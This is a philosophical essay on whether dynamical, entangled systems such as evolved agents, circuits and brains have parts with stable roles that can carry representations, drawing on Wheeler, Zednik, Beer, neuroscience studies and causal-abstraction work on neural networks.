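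Kirchhoff also argues that we need representational explanation to distinguish activities that involve intentionality (being about something) and autonomous behaviour from mere reactions to the situation. An animal that searches for hidden food, for example, seems to differ in this way from a plant that turns towards the sun. But we could draw this distinction by ascribing content to the whole animal and not to the plant, which leaves open whether anything in the animal's brain represents the food.

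### Can an entangled system have working parts?

Zednik (2011), in *The Nature of Dynamical Explanation*, challenges the claim that continuous reciprocal causation prevents us from assigning roles to parts. A mechanistic explanation identifies a system's parts and what each does, and shows how their organisation produces the system's behaviour. Zednik argues that the mathematics of dynamical systems can provide one even when the parts continuously influence one another.

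Zednik's main example is a simulated agent that Randall Beer described in 2003. A circle or a diamond falls towards the agent, which must catch circles and avoid diamonds. The agent scans the object by moving back and forth, then settles underneath it or to one side. Fourteen equations describe the agent's neurons, and two more describe its horizontal position and the object's height. Following Beer, Zednik takes the first fourteen to describe the agent's embodied brain and the last two to describe the environment. The brain and environment are coupled, since the object's relative position affects the neurons and the neurons move the agent.

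To explain the scanning, Beer first worked out, for each relative position of agent and object, the horizontal velocity at which the agent would settle if its sensory input stayed constant. This produced a map with regions where the agent tends to move towards the object and others where it tends to move away. He then drew the agent's actual paths on the map. When the agent enters a region where it tends to move in the direction opposite to its current motion, it reverses if it stays there long enough and overshoots if it leaves too soon. The scanning is a particular series of these reversals and overshoots.

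The map also predicts the effects of changes to the agent. If a researcher alters the agent so that a central region of the map shrinks, the agent avoids objects more often, and if the region grows, the agent catches them more often. Zednik takes this as evidence that the map describes a real mechanism, because a good description of a mechanism should let us work out how to change its behaviour.

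This convincingly answers anyone who thinks that coupling alone rules out mechanistic explanation. Beer's method resembles clamping the arms of the governor, except that he then restores the feedback. It works because the brain and the environment follow the same equations whether or not the loop is closed. The coupling prevents us from predicting either one without information about the other. Zednik goes further and says that it makes precise predictions about either effectively impossible, but a computer can calculate both by running all sixteen equations together.

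It is less clear whether the example also answers Wheeler. Zednik counts any two systems that continuously influence each other as a case of continuous reciprocal causation. By this standard, the governor and the engine qualify, as do the two units with a fixed coupling of 0.9. Wheeler's definition also requires many parts whose contributions change radically. Dividing the world into one brain and one environment does not show that we can explain such a system.

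This division also does not single out anything inside the agent's embodied brain as a representation, because the entire embodied brain is one of the two parts. Beer also studied the individual neurons. In trials with circles, the separate contributions of four interneurons, which lie between the sensory and motor neurons, add up to roughly the overall map. A fifth seems to play no significant role. These contributions are what each interneuron sends to the motor neurons in a given position. But the interneurons also send signals to one another, so removing one could change what the others send. The four maps alone cannot show that each interneuron has a role it would keep if the others changed.

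Zednik accepts that Beer's methods may not extend to larger and more realistic systems, where continuous reciprocal causation is more common. This matters because the difficulty Wheeler describes grows with the number of interacting parts.

#### Separate operations without separate parts

Researchers may also be able to identify a subtask that no separate part performs. Zednik describes a network that Jeffrey Elman trained to predict the next word in a sentence. Elman's analysis found that the network distinguished singular from plural nouns, subjects from objects, and verbs that require a direct object from those that merely allow one or exclude it. Each of these three operations involved the whole hidden layer, so nobody could assign it to a single unit.

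His other example concerns an error that infants make in the first year of life. After reaching several times for a toy hidden at place A, they watch someone hide it at place B and still reach for A. Esther Thelen and colleagues (2001) modelled this with a field of points, each standing for a place where the infant might reach. The points excite or inhibit their neighbours, and the infant reaches for a place when its point becomes active enough. The input S to each point is a sum of three terms:

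S = S(task) + S(specific) + S(memory).

The first term reflects the fixed layout of the task, the second the cue on the current trial, and the third the infant's earlier reaches. These three inputs have distinct roles, even though the activity of each point depends on that of many other points.

These examples weaken the inference that a system without separate parts has no separate subtasks. But the inputs in the infant model are separate because the researchers wrote them as separate terms. Zednik calls such a model a sketch of a mechanism, and Thelen and colleagues intended to look for brain areas that might implement it. Until someone identifies areas that do, it remains possible that the infant's brain produces the same reaches without keeping the three influences separate.

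Some dynamical explanations do not identify any subtasks at all. If people move their two index fingers rhythmically, they can hold either a mirror-image pattern or a parallel one, like windscreen wipers, but at high speeds only the mirror-image pattern is stable. The model of Haken, Kelso and Bunz (1985) describes this with one equation:

φ′ = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ.

Here φ is 0° for the mirror-image pattern and 180° for the parallel one, and b/a becomes smaller as the fingers move faster. Near 180°, a small deviation shrinks only if 4b is greater than a, so the parallel pattern becomes unstable when b/a falls below 0.25. The model predicts the switch correctly, but it describes only the relation between the fingers, not the mechanism that moves them. If we could explain an entangled brain only in this way, the explanation might predict its behaviour well but include no parts that could count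 as producers or consumers of information.

### Does a representation need a stable role?

The remaining premise is that representation requires homuncularity. Wheeler allows that some representations are short-lived, such as temporary maps that a system builds while it acts, so a vehicle need not persist across contexts. But he still requires the system that builds and uses such a map to consist of modules.

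Clark allows more variety, suggesting that the vehicles of content could be dynamical patterns of almost any kind, including patterns that form only in response to the current context. On this view, finding that a part's contribution keeps changing would not show that nothing in the system represents anything, because the vehicle might be a pattern that involves different parts at different times. In *The Dynamical Challenge*, Clark (1997) had already argued that dynamical and representational accounts of the same behaviour may sometimes complement each other.

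In the three-unit example, a process that adds x and y three units of time after the signal gets 0.74 if z has been 0.9, but only 0.003 if z has been −0.9. When z has been −0.9, the trace is in the difference between x and y, so adding them does not recover it. A process that also receives z, and adds or subtracts accordingly, can recover the trace in both contexts. So a vehicle can vary with context if the process that uses it varies in step. In this example, that process has a constant subtask, although the combination of units that carries the trace changes. If every process that could use the trace changed as much as the vehicles do, it would be much harder to say that anything was using the trace.

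Zednik hopes that dynamical explanations will help researchers look for representations by treating the parts of a mechanism as producers and consumers of information. He notes that others have already done this for Beer's agent and for the model of infant reaching. He adds that truly reconciling dynamical explanation with representation would require a notion of representation that suits continuous, physically spread-out processes. Wheeler's notion may be too strict because it requires modules, but counting any pattern that correlates with the world as a representation would bring back the problems with mere correlation.

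Wheeler's claim that it becomes "progressively more difficult" to specify the roles of parts is also ambiguous. He defines a homuncular system as one that we can usefully divide into subsystems. If what is useful depends on our methods, a better method could turn a system without representations into one with them, without any change in the system. If homuncularity is instead a fact about the system, our difficulty in finding subsystems is only evidence that there are none. Wheeler's argument is more plausible on this second reading, but it then needs experiments showing that the parts really lack stable roles.

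## How far real and evolved systems come apart into components

Wheeler's argument depends on how the parts of real systems behave. Researchers have investigated this by recording from the parts, damaging or silencing them, and analysing small artificial systems in detail. Parts may still have separate roles even if recordings show that activity throughout a system correlates with one variable, such as the position of an object, or if damage shows that a behaviour needs many parts. For example, most of the moving parts in a car's engine move faster when the car speeds up, and removing any of dozens of parts would stop the car, but each part still has its own job.

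The argument instead requires evidence that a part's contribution changes with what the other parts are doing. Wheeler describes the troublesome contributions as "massively context-sensitive", so a few small changes in contribution would not be enough.

### A circuit that evolved on a chip

In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) let artificial evolution design a circuit on a real chip. The chip contained small logic units, or cells, and a computer could set each cell's function and its connections to its neighbours. Thompson used 100 cells in one corner. The circuit had to distinguish two tones, of 1 and 10 kilohertz, by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. The circuit had no clock to time the tones. Each cell reacted within 5 nanoseconds, whereas one cycle of the lower tone lasted a millisecond, at least 200,000 times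 as long.

An engineer would normally divide such a circuit into parts simple enough to understand separately and restrict how they interact. Thompson imposed no such structure. He started with 50 random circuits and bred each new generation mainly from those that separated the tones best. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit made no visible errors.

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson first traced the wiring. Only about half of the circuit lay on a path that could lead to the output. He then looked for the largest set of cells that he could hold at constant values without harming performance. A program repeatedly picked a cell at random, fixed its output at 0 or 1, and tested the circuit, releasing the cell if the circuit did worse. Thirty-two cells had to remain free.

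Some of these 32 cells were not on any path to the output. Fixing the values of those in the top left corner caused stray pulses or a slight delay. Fixing the value of another severely disrupted the circuit, although no neighbouring cell used its output and only two working connections passed through it. Thompson suggests that these cells affected their neighbours through the shared power supply or through electromagnetic coupling. Although the manufacturer had designed the cells as components in Haugeland's sense, they were therefore not components in this circuit, because some of their interactions bypassed the wires between them.

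This is good evidence that the behaviour needed many parts and that a wiring diagram can omit causes that matter. It does not show that the cells' contributions changed from moment to moment, because Thompson measured how the output changed when he held a cell fixed, not what the cell had been doing before. A cell that disturbs its neighbour through the power supply may do so in the same way all the time.

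The circuit also depended on temperature. It worked over the range of about 10°C in which it had evolved, but made occasional errors when a light bulb warmed the chip to 43°C or a cool breeze cooled it to 23.5°C. Temperature affects all the cells at once, so its influence is more like that of the lighting on Harvey and colleagues' robot than like parts changing one another. When Thompson moved the design to a different region of the chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent, which suggests that it had come to rely on the physical peculiarities of its original cells, but only to a limited extent.

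Thompson's search also shows that damaging one part at a time can mislead. Fixing any one of several cells in the top left corner made too little difference for the program to detect, but fixing all of them had a noticeable effect. Backups create a similar problem. If either of two cells could do a job alone, fixing one would change nothing, and the other would then seem indispensable. An experimenter could look for backups by fixing cells in pairs. Testing all 496 pairs of the 32 cells would take about 41 minutes at Thompson's rate of five seconds per test, but testing combinations of every size, about 4.3 billion in all, would take about 680 years.

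The effect of removing a part can depend on the context even when the part's contribution is constant, so even a complete set of removal tests might not show whether contributions change. For example, if two lamps light a room, switching one off leaves the room dark only if the other is already off, yet each lamp gives the same light whenever it is on.

### Roles at particular moments

*The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (Beer, 2003) describes a simulated agent that catches circles and avoids diamonds. A researcher can observe every part of the agent at every moment. Its seven sensory neurons send signals to five interneurons, which send signals to one another and to two motor neurons. The agent scored 97 per cent on 10,000 random trials.

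Beer could not find a single moment at which the agent decided what to do. He swapped a circle for a diamond at different times during its fall and found that the agent could commit to catching it and later lose that commitment. After some swaps the agent caught the object as if it were still a circle, and after others it moved away. Its response also depended on distance. When Beer held an object still at a vertical distance of 75 units, the agent moved under a circle and away from a diamond, but at 50 units it did the reverse.

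He could nonetheless assign roles to the interneurons. Four of them form two mirror-image pairs. The neurons in one pair respond mainly to objects on their own side, and those in the other mainly to objects on the opposite side. Usually only one of the four is active at a time.

Beer also explained what makes the agent stop under a circle. Interneuron 9 is active while the agent scans in one direction. During the earlier scans, signals from the sensory neurons shut it off as the object crosses the middle of the agent's view. On the last scan, interneuron 12 becomes active and shuts interneuron 9 off sooner. To test this explanation, Beer cut the connection from 12 to 9 just as the object entered the region where the agent would normally stop. The agent overshot and then avoided the circle as it would a diamond.

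This experiment shows what a connection contributes at one moment, which permanent damage cannot show. Average scores may hide such contributions. When Beer removed interneuron 10, the agent's score for avoiding diamonds barely changed, from 99.38 to 99.18 per cent, but its score for catching circles fell from 95.08 to 88.77 per cent. He attributes the fall to a small but crucial effect the neuron has at one point in the behaviour. He left the neuron out of the rest of his analysis, which is reasonable for an outline of how the agent works, but a complete account of its parts would have to include it.

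The contributions in this agent depend on context only to a modest degree. The connections have fixed strengths, so interneuron 12 always inhibits interneuron 9. What varies is how much difference the inhibition makes. A neuron's output o lies between 0 and 1, and a small change in its input eventually changes o by an amount proportional to

o(1 − o).

This is 0.25 when o is 0.5 but about 0.05 when o is 0.95, so the same small change has about five times as much effect in the first case. In the previous section's three-unit example, by contrast, one unit's influence on another could change from excitation to inhibition.

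The agent's recurrent network evolved without any pressure to be modular, yet it has parts with describable roles. But these roles do not correspond to the contents we might expect, and Beer found no detectors for circles or corners. Although the agent sorts objects mainly by width, treating those wider than about 33 units as diamonds, he found no evidence that any combination of interneurons represented width. He concludes that a particular error caused by disturbing a part can "at best be taken as evidence of a dynamical role". So even if Wheeler is right that representation requires separable parts, finding such parts is not enough to establish that a system represents.

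The object is always in view in this task, so the agent has little need for a stand-in for it. Beer and Paul Williams later studied agents with a stronger need. In *Information and Dynamics in Brain Body Environment Systems*, a talk at the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in the Sciences, Beer describes a task in which two objects fall one after the other. The agent has to catch the second object only when the first was larger, and otherwise has to move out of its way, so something must preserve information about the first object's size until the second arrives.

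Beer and Williams used information theory to trace how information about the objects moves through such an agent and combines into a decision. Measuring how much of this information each neuron carries over time shows where it is at each stage, which a description of the agent's dynamics may leave unclear.

Evolution produced both largely disembodied strategies and strongly embodied ones. An embodied agent could, for instance, stop at a position that depends on the first object's size, so that its position preserves the information. Solutions to the same task can therefore differ in whether the nervous system stores the size. To learn whether the agent uses the information, a researcher would still have to change the state that carries it and see whether the agent then misjudges the second object.

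### Signals that change how other parts respond

Beer's agent has fixed connections, but biological neurons also release chemicals that change how other neurons respond. Husbands, Smith and colleagues (1998), in *Better Living Through Chemistry*, introduced GasNets, artificial networks with a simplified version of this process. GasNets were inspired by nitric oxide, a gas that diffuses through brain tissue and affects neurons with no direct connection to the one that released it. Each node in a GasNet has a position on a plane and may release one of two simulated gases when its activity, or the concentration of a gas around it, passes a threshold. The gas builds up over several steps, and its concentration falls with distance from the node.

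A node's output is

O = tanh(KI + b),

where I is its total input, b is a constant, and tanh is an S-shaped function that keeps the output between −1 and 1. The gases change K. With b at 0 and an input of 0.5, the output is 0.76 if K is 2, and −0.76 if K is −2. A gas can therefore reverse a node's response to the same input.

*Neuronal Plasticity and Temporal Adaptivity* (Smith, Husbands and colleagues, 2002) gives the exact rule for a later version. K can take 13 values, from −4 to 4. One gas moves a node's K up this list and the other moves it down. If K starts at the fifth value, −0.25, the first gas at half its maximum concentration moves it halfway to the end of the list, to the ninth value, 0.25. This reverses the direction of the node's response.

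The networks controlled a robot with much the same task as Harvey and colleagues' robot, but under very variable lighting. Successful GasNets consistently evolved after fewer trials than networks without gas. Smith and colleagues examined some of the successful networks and found that the gas could filter out noise from the sensors, generate a regular rhythm, or switch the network from one stable state to another. In one network, they analysed the rhythm-generating nodes as a separate unit.

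In these networks, the activity of some nodes changes how others respond while the robot is moving, which is the feature that matters for Wheeler's argument. Yet the researchers could identify subtasks and, in at least one case, the nodes that performed them. The networks were small, starting from ten nodes, so large ones may be harder to analyse. Networks without gas also learned the task, so the faster evolution is not evidence that the task requires changing contributions.

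Eve Marder and other biologists have studied a natural circuit of similar size, the stomatogastric ganglion of crabs and lobsters. Its roughly 30 neurons control stomach movements. One rhythm repeats about once a second and filters food, while a slower one moves the teeth that grind it. The biologists can recognise each neuron from one animal to the next and have mapped the neurons' connections.

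Neuromodulators, chemicals that change the properties of neurons and their connections, make this circuit produce many different patterns. Some neurons fire in time with the fast rhythm in one condition and with the slow rhythm in another. In 1993, Bruce Johnson, Jack Peck and Ronald Harris-Warrick reported that dopamine could reverse the sign of certain connections in the lobster's circuit, changing excitation to inhibition or inhibition to excitation. A map of the connections is therefore not enough to determine what each neuron does.

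The evidence from crabs and lobsters is better than evidence from damage, because biologists can stimulate one neuron and record another's response with and without a modulator. This measures the contribution directly and can rule out the explanation that applied to the two lamps. Some of the neurons that release modulators also receive signals from the circuit, so the circuit and these neurons influence each other.

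However, these changes mostly happen over seconds or minutes, as the modulators change. While the chemical conditions remain stable, biologists can still say which neurons set the pace of a rhythm and which follow. The circuit is like several machines built from the same parts. This fits Wheeler's own suggestion that continuous reciprocal causation might govern the transitions between homuncular mechanisms. It is less like the case his argument requires, in which no role lasts long enough to be identified.

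### Activity that correlates with everything

Researchers cannot test every connection in a mammal's brain, so many studies rely on recordings. In 2013, Mattia Rigotti and colleagues analysed 237 neurons from the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. The monkeys saw two objects one after the other and then, depending on the trial, had to recognise the sequence when it appeared again or reproduce it by looking at the objects in the right order. Many neurons had mixed selectivity, meaning their firing depended on a combination of the objects and the task.

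Rigotti and colleagues could decode each aspect of the task from the population even after they had statistically removed every individual cell's preference for that aspect. They also argued that one form of mixing is useful. Suppose x is 1 for one object and −1 for another, and y is 1 for one task and −1 for the other. A later neuron must become active only when x and y are equal. If it receives one cell that signals x and another that signals y, it can compute only a weighted sum,

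ax + by + c.

The weighted sum ax + by + c must be positive when x and y are both 1 and when both are −1. Adding those two sums gives 2c, so c must be positive. But the sum must be negative in the two remaining cases, which also add up to 2c, so c must also be negative, and no choice of weights works. A cell that signals the product xy solves the problem, because xy is 1 in the first two cases and −1 in the other two.

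Such a cell prefers one object in the first task and the other object in the second. It always signals the product of task and object, even though its contribution may seem to change with context. A cell with mixed selectivity can therefore have a stable role, but a description of that role has to mention both variables. When the monkeys made mistakes, this mixing was weaker, while the objects they had seen could still be read from the population. The mixing is therefore correlated with success, but this doesn't show that it causes success.

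The largest recordings so far come from the International Brain Laboratory, which published a map of activity across the mouse brain in 2025. Twelve laboratories trained 139 mice on the same task. A striped pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel to bring it to the centre. The pattern was more likely to appear on one side for a series of trials, so the mouse could also use its recent experience to predict the side. The researchers inserted probes 699 times and recorded 621,733 neurons in 279 brain areas. About 75,000 of these recordings met strict criteria for a clear signal from a single neuron.

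Activity related to the upcoming movement appeared almost everywhere, and responses to the reward were also widespread. Responses to the pattern were more limited. They began in areas known to process vision and then spread to parts of the midbrain and hindbrain.

The recordings show that information about movement is widely available in the brain. They do not show that every area helps to choose the movement, since an area may receive a copy of a decision made elsewhere or respond to changes in posture. They also leave open how far the brain can be divided into components, because areas that receive the same information may use it differently.

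As in the Pong study, successful decoding shows that information is available, but not that the brain uses it. Failure to decode shows even less, because another decoder or a larger sample might succeed.

### Silencing an area in different conditions

In 2016, Leor Katz and colleagues compared two brain areas in monkeys that judged the direction of moving dots. Neural activity in both areas was correlated with the judgement. Silencing the middle temporal area, which processes visual motion, severely impaired performance, but silencing the lateral intraparietal area had no measurable effect on the monkeys' choices.

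The lack of an effect is a clear reason not to infer a causal role from a correlation, but it does not prove that the lateral intraparietal area normally contributes nothing. In 2022, Danique Jeurissen and colleagues found that silencing this area did affect decisions, but the effect faded within a session and over successive sessions, apparently because other areas compensated.

Silencing a brain region may also exaggerate its importance. Timothy Otchy and colleagues reported in 2015 that suddenly silencing one region in zebra finches disrupted their song, but birds that had permanently lost the region soon sang normally again. The sudden loss had presumably disturbed other circuits that could produce the song by themselves. Silencing or damaging a region shows how the rest of the brain works without it, which does not always reveal what the region normally does.

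In some newer experiments, researchers silence the same areas in more than one condition, which brings them closer to Wheeler's question. In 2019, Lucas Pinto and colleagues trained mice to run through virtual mazes. When a visible guide showed them which way to turn, silencing only a few areas of the cortex impaired the mice. When they had to count up evidence along the way or remember it, silencing areas across much of the cortex impaired them. Yet imaging showed that brain activity built up widely in both the guided task and the counting task, even though only a few areas were necessary for the guided one.

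Whether an animal needs a brain area can depend on what it has learned before as well as on the current task. Charlotte Arlt and colleagues reported in 2022 that mice could perform a simple navigation task almost normally without the posterior parietal and retrosplenial cortex, but mice that had previously learned more complex tasks needed both areas for the same simple one.

These studies show that the effect of losing an area varies with context, but not yet that the area's contribution varies in the way Wheeler's argument requires. An area could perform the same operation throughout even if only some tasks rely on it, just as switching off a lamp leaves a room dark only when no other lamp is on. The differences also arise between tasks or over weeks of training, whereas continuous reciprocal causation concerns what happens while an animal is acting.

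In a 2021 study, Guang Chen and colleagues trained mice to remember which way to lick, and recorded from the frontal cortex on both sides of the brain while briefly disturbing one side. The two sides normally coordinated their activity. In some mice, each side kept its memory when the researchers disturbed the other, while in others the disturbance spread. Memory was more robust in the mice whose frontal cortex was more modular. The researchers also found evidence of a gating process that let the two sides share information but limited the spread of a disturbance.

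The two sides of the cortex were therefore nearly decomposable in some animals and less so in others, although all had learned the same task. If this variation is common, there may be no general answer to whether a nervous system has separable parts, even for one species and one behaviour. The connection between the two sides changed while the mouse was remembering, yet the change helped keep them separate. Wheeler treats changing interactions as a threat to separate roles, but a brain may also use them to protect those roles.

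## States of the whole system as vehicles

Even if no part of a system has a separate role, the joint state of many parts may carry a content. O'Brien (1998), in *Connectionism, Analogicity and Mental Content*, points out that connectionism added an interest in the vehicles of mental representation to the older interest in computation. Shea (2007), in *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems*, asks researchers to be explicit about which things in a network they take to carry content. According to Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Shea suggests that a vehicle could be a set of points in the state space of a group of units.

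Williams and colleagues note that people who study artificial networks use the word "feature" both for a direction in a network's state space and for whatever the direction stands for, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The direction is a possible vehicle, and the bridge is its content.

### Regions, directions, attractors and paths

A region of state space works well as a vehicle for a content that is either present or absent. Suppose a network sorts pictures of cats and dogs, and all the cat pictures produce states in one region of the hidden layer's state space. Any given unit may be active for some cat pictures and inactive for others. But if the next layer responds the same way to every state in the region, the output depends on whether the state is in the region, so we can treat the region as the vehicle.

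A direction is well suited to representing something that comes in degrees, such as the height of the ball in the Pong study. According to Baker and colleagues, similar weighted sums are part of why researchers say neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, a visual area in primates, represent what kind of object an animal is seeing.

Attractors could also be vehicles. *Representation in Dynamical Systems* (Hutson, 2021) describes 1987 work by Christine Skarda and Walter Freeman, who recorded electrical activity from the olfactory bulbs of rabbits. Before a smell arrived, the activity was chaotic, meaning it stayed within bounds but never exactly repeated. When a rabbit smelled something it had learned to recognise, the activity settled into a repeating cycle specific to that smell. When the rabbit learned a new smell, the cycles for the old ones shifted slightly but remained. On this account,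 the vehicle for a smell is a cycle in the activity of the whole bulb. The recordings show that the cycles correlate with the smells, but not that the rest of the brain uses the cycles to tell smells apart.

Finally, a vehicle might be a path through state space, as Clark and van Gelder both allow. It is not obvious what a path could carry that a single state could not. If a system follows fixed equations and nothing outside affects it, two paths through its complete state space can't cross, because the present state determines what happens next. Paths matter more when we follow only some of the variables or when the input keeps changing. For example, a Watt governor's arms can be at the same angle while rising or falling, but only a process that responds to the order of events could use this difference.

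In these examples, the "whole system" is part of something larger. The next layer uses the state of the network's hidden layer, and other parts of the rabbit's brain presumably use the state of the olfactory bulb. If the vehicle were the state of the entire brain, no other part of the brain would be left to use it, so the user would have to be the body, or the brain itself a moment later. This is possible, but it makes it hard to distinguish a brain that uses a representation from a brain whose present state simply affects its next one.

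### Structural representation

A state may also owe its content to its relations with other states. Lee and Calder (2023), in *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)*, defend an increasingly popular account of structural representation, with four conditions:

- Relations within the representation mirror relations among the things it represents.
- The system relies on this match to guide its actions.
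- The system can use the representation when those things are absent.
- The system can detect when the match is too poor for the task.

Their main example is the rat's "cognitive map". Certain cells in the hippocampus each fire when the rat is in a particular place, and the strength of the connections between these cells corresponds to the distances between the places. The rat seems to exploit this correspondence when it plans a route.

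The relations could also hold among states of a whole population. In the Pong study, points along the direction for the ball's height have the same order as the heights. The population is in only one of these states at a time, but a process that always reads the same direction would treat a small difference in activity as a small difference in height. If the monkey's brain contains such a process, the match between the two orders helps explain why the monkey succeeds.

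A match in structure is not enough to determine what something represents. Suppose four cells have connections that match the distances between four towns at the corners of a square. We can pair the cells with the towns in eight ways that preserve the distances, because we can turn the square or flip it over. The same connections also match any other four things with the same pattern of distances, such as the corners of a chessboard. The philosopher Mark Sprevak calls the general problem "massive indeterminacy".

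Lee and Calder answer that the content also depends on what the system uses the structure for. They distinguish the target of a representation, which is what the system applies it to, from its content. If a rat learns a map of one maze and then uses it in a new maze, the target is the new maze, but the content is still the old one. The map is inaccurate to the extent that the two mazes differ. This explains how a map can be wrong, but not what makes something the target.

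In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Shea answers that content depends on the functions that inner states serve, and that these functions can come from evolution, learning or design (Landau and Keren, *The Concept of Representation in ML*, 2026). An inner state must reliably help produce successful behaviour, and one of these processes must have stabilised that success. If rats keep finding food because the connections between certain cells match the layout of a maze, and learning preserves those connections for this reason, the cells represent places in the maze and not corners of a chessboard.

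This answer makes content depend on history. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and happens to produce an exact copy of a living person, "Swampman". Shea accepts that Swampman's inner states would have no settled content at first, though they could acquire it as Swampman interacted with the world and learned from the results. Someone who believes Swampman could immediately think about lunch will find this hard to accept. But without appealing to history or use, we have no obvious way to choose among all the things that share a structure.

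Another objection is that the four conditions include too much. The philosopher Marco Facchin argues that some simple detectors meet them. For example, the bending of the metal strip in a thermostat mirrors changes in temperature and helps to control the heating, and an engineer could add the features that the other conditions require. Lee and Calder reply that we could accept these more elaborate detectors as representations, or treat representation as a matter of degree and say that the rat's map has a richer structure than the metal strip. Both replies seem reasonable, but either one makes it less informative to learn that something is a structural representation.

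Landau and Keren discuss a similar problem in research on artificial networks. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues measured how similarly each network responded to the inputs in a pair, then compared these similarities across networks. They matched more closely in larger and more capable networks. Huh and colleagues suggested that the networks were converging on a shared representation of reality. But two networks' similarities can match without our knowing what any of their states represents. In 2026, Fabian Gröger and colleagues also showed that larger networks offer more opportunities for accidental matches. Much of the reported match disappeared when they corrected for this, although similarities at a more local level remained.

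### Changing one content in a mixed state

We can test what a state represents by changing it and seeing what happens. With distributed vehicles, we need to know which change to make. Consider a device that calculates the value of the coins in a box. Let a be the number of one-pound coins and b the number of two-pound coins, so the output should be a + 2b. The device stores these numbers in two units, whose activities are

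u = (a + b)/√2

v = (a − b)/√2.

Neither unit holds a or b alone. The next stage computes (3u − v)/√2, which equals a + 2b.

Suppose the base input is a single one-pound coin, so a = 1 and b = 0. The source input, which supplies the replacement values, is a single two-pound coin, so a = 0 and b = 1. We run the device on the base input, replace part of its state with the corresponding part of its state for the source input, and look at the output.

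| What we replace | u and v afterwards | a and b afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.71 and 0.71 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| Unit u | 0.71 and 0.71 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| Unit v | 0.71 and −0.71 | 0 and 1 | 2 |
| The component along the a-direction | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| The component along the b-direction | 1.41 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 3 |

Replacing u has no effect, because u depends only on the total number of coins, which is one in both cases. Replacing v changes both a and b. We can change a without changing b by moving the state along the diagonal where u and v change by equal amounts. The output then falls from 1 to 0, as it should when we take the only coin out of the box. An experimenter who tested only single units might miss this and conclude that the device doesn't store the number of one-pound coins separately.

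### Causal abstraction

The coin device has two correct descriptions. A detailed causal model describes how u and v produce the output. A simpler model has variables A and B for the numbers of one-pound and two-pound coins, and its output is A + 2B. The simpler model is a causal abstraction of the detailed one, because we can pair their states and interventions so that paired interventions have corresponding effects.

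Geiger and colleagues state this condition as

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

L is the detailed model and H is the simpler one. Run gives the values a model's variables take when it runs, and i is an intervention on L. The mapping τ translates states of L into states of H, and ω translates interventions on L into interventions on H. In the coin example, i moves u and v to 0, and ω(i) sets A to 0. We get no coins and an output of 0 whether we intervene on the units and then translate the result, or intervene directly on H.

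Geiger and colleagues use this idea to explain what it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation. In their account, a system implements a computational model if we can get the model from the system in two steps. We first recode the system's variables, as we recoded u and v into a and b, making sure that no two states get the same code. We then group the new variables and ignore distinctions within each group.

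The main example is a task that psychologists have given to children and animals. The participant sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the objects in one pair are related in the same way as the objects in the other. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. Humans and chimpanzees can do this, though two-year-olds and chimpanzees need some help from symbols. One obvious method is to check each pair separately and then compare the results.

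In a hand-built network that uses this method, we can assign each check to a group of units. One unit is active if the first object's value is larger than the second's, and another is active if it is smaller. Both are inactive if the values are equal, so the two units show whether the pair matches. Networks that learn the task don't separate the checks so neatly. In earlier work, Geiger, Zhengxuan Wu and others could not find separate groups of units for the two checks in a trained network, but found the checks after rotating the axes of a hidden layer's state space, much as we went from u and v to a and b.

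### Information, use and misrepresentation

If a child solves this task by checking each pair, we might say that one of the child's inner states represents whether the two items in the second pair are the same. Geiger and colleagues consider Harding's three criteria from 2023 for such a claim. The state must carry information about whether the items are the same, the child must use it to do the task, and the state must be able to misrepresent the pair.

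The corresponding variable in the computational model meets all three. It normally matches whether the two objects are the same, and the final comparison relies on it. If an experimenter sets the variable to "different" when the objects are the same, the variable is wrong, and so is the final answer, provided the other check is right. Geiger and colleagues suggest that a brain or network that implements the model inherits these contents. The vehicle might be a region or direction in the state space, as Shea proposed.

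Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit in which the vehicle is harder to picture. It takes two pairs of inputs and has two inner units. The first unit checks whether the first pair matches. The second receives all four inputs and computes the final answer, which the output copies. No unit checks the second pair, but that pair matches exactly when the two inner units agree, so we can recode the circuit as one that checks each pair separately.

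Under this recoding, we can't make the circuit treat the first pair as different just by changing the first unit, because nothing reads that unit. We also have to replace the second unit's function with one that looks only at the second pair and gives the opposite of the usual answer. Geiger and colleagues say that we have to think of the vehicle in such a case in terms of the operations that put the circuit into the relevant condition, rather than as a set of points. But we built the separate check into the intervention ourselves, so the fact that the output changes as the simpler model predicts is weak evidence that the original circuit ever used one.

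### When any mapping is allowed

Philosophers had already worried that it is too easy to match a physical system with a computation. In the 1980s and 1990s, Hilary Putnam and John Searle attacked theories on which a system implements a program if we can match its successive states with the program's. A clock passes through many different states, so we could match them with the steps of almost any program. David Chalmers replied that the causal relations among the system's parts must also match those among the program's parts.

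The coin device shows why this reply may not solve the problem. Suppose the box never holds more than one coin of each kind, so that it has four possible states. We can describe these states by a and b, or by a and s, where s is 1 if the box has equal numbers of the two kinds of coin and 0 otherwise. Both descriptions give causal models that correctly predict the effects of their own interventions, but they differ in what counts as changing a alone. If we start with a single one-pound coin and set a to 0 while keeping b the same, the box becomes empty and the output is 0. If we keep s the same instead, the box must contain a two-pound coin, and the output is 2.

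Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a much more general result. If we allow any one-to-one recoding of each layer's states, then under five assumptions, every neural network that solves a task implements every algorithm for that task. They assume that:

1. the possible inputs are countable, like the finite strings of text
2. different inputs always produce different states in every layer
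3. every layer has some state that would produce each possible output
4. the network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables
5. the network solves the task.

Roughly, the recoding can work like an enormous lookup table, so it can fit the algorithm even if the network never computed the algorithm's variables. Every input puts the network in a different state, so the recoding can identify the input and assign the variables the values they should have for it. When we replace the value of one variable, we get a new combination of values. The network has so many unused states that the recoding can match this combination with a state that happens to produce the output the algorithm requires.

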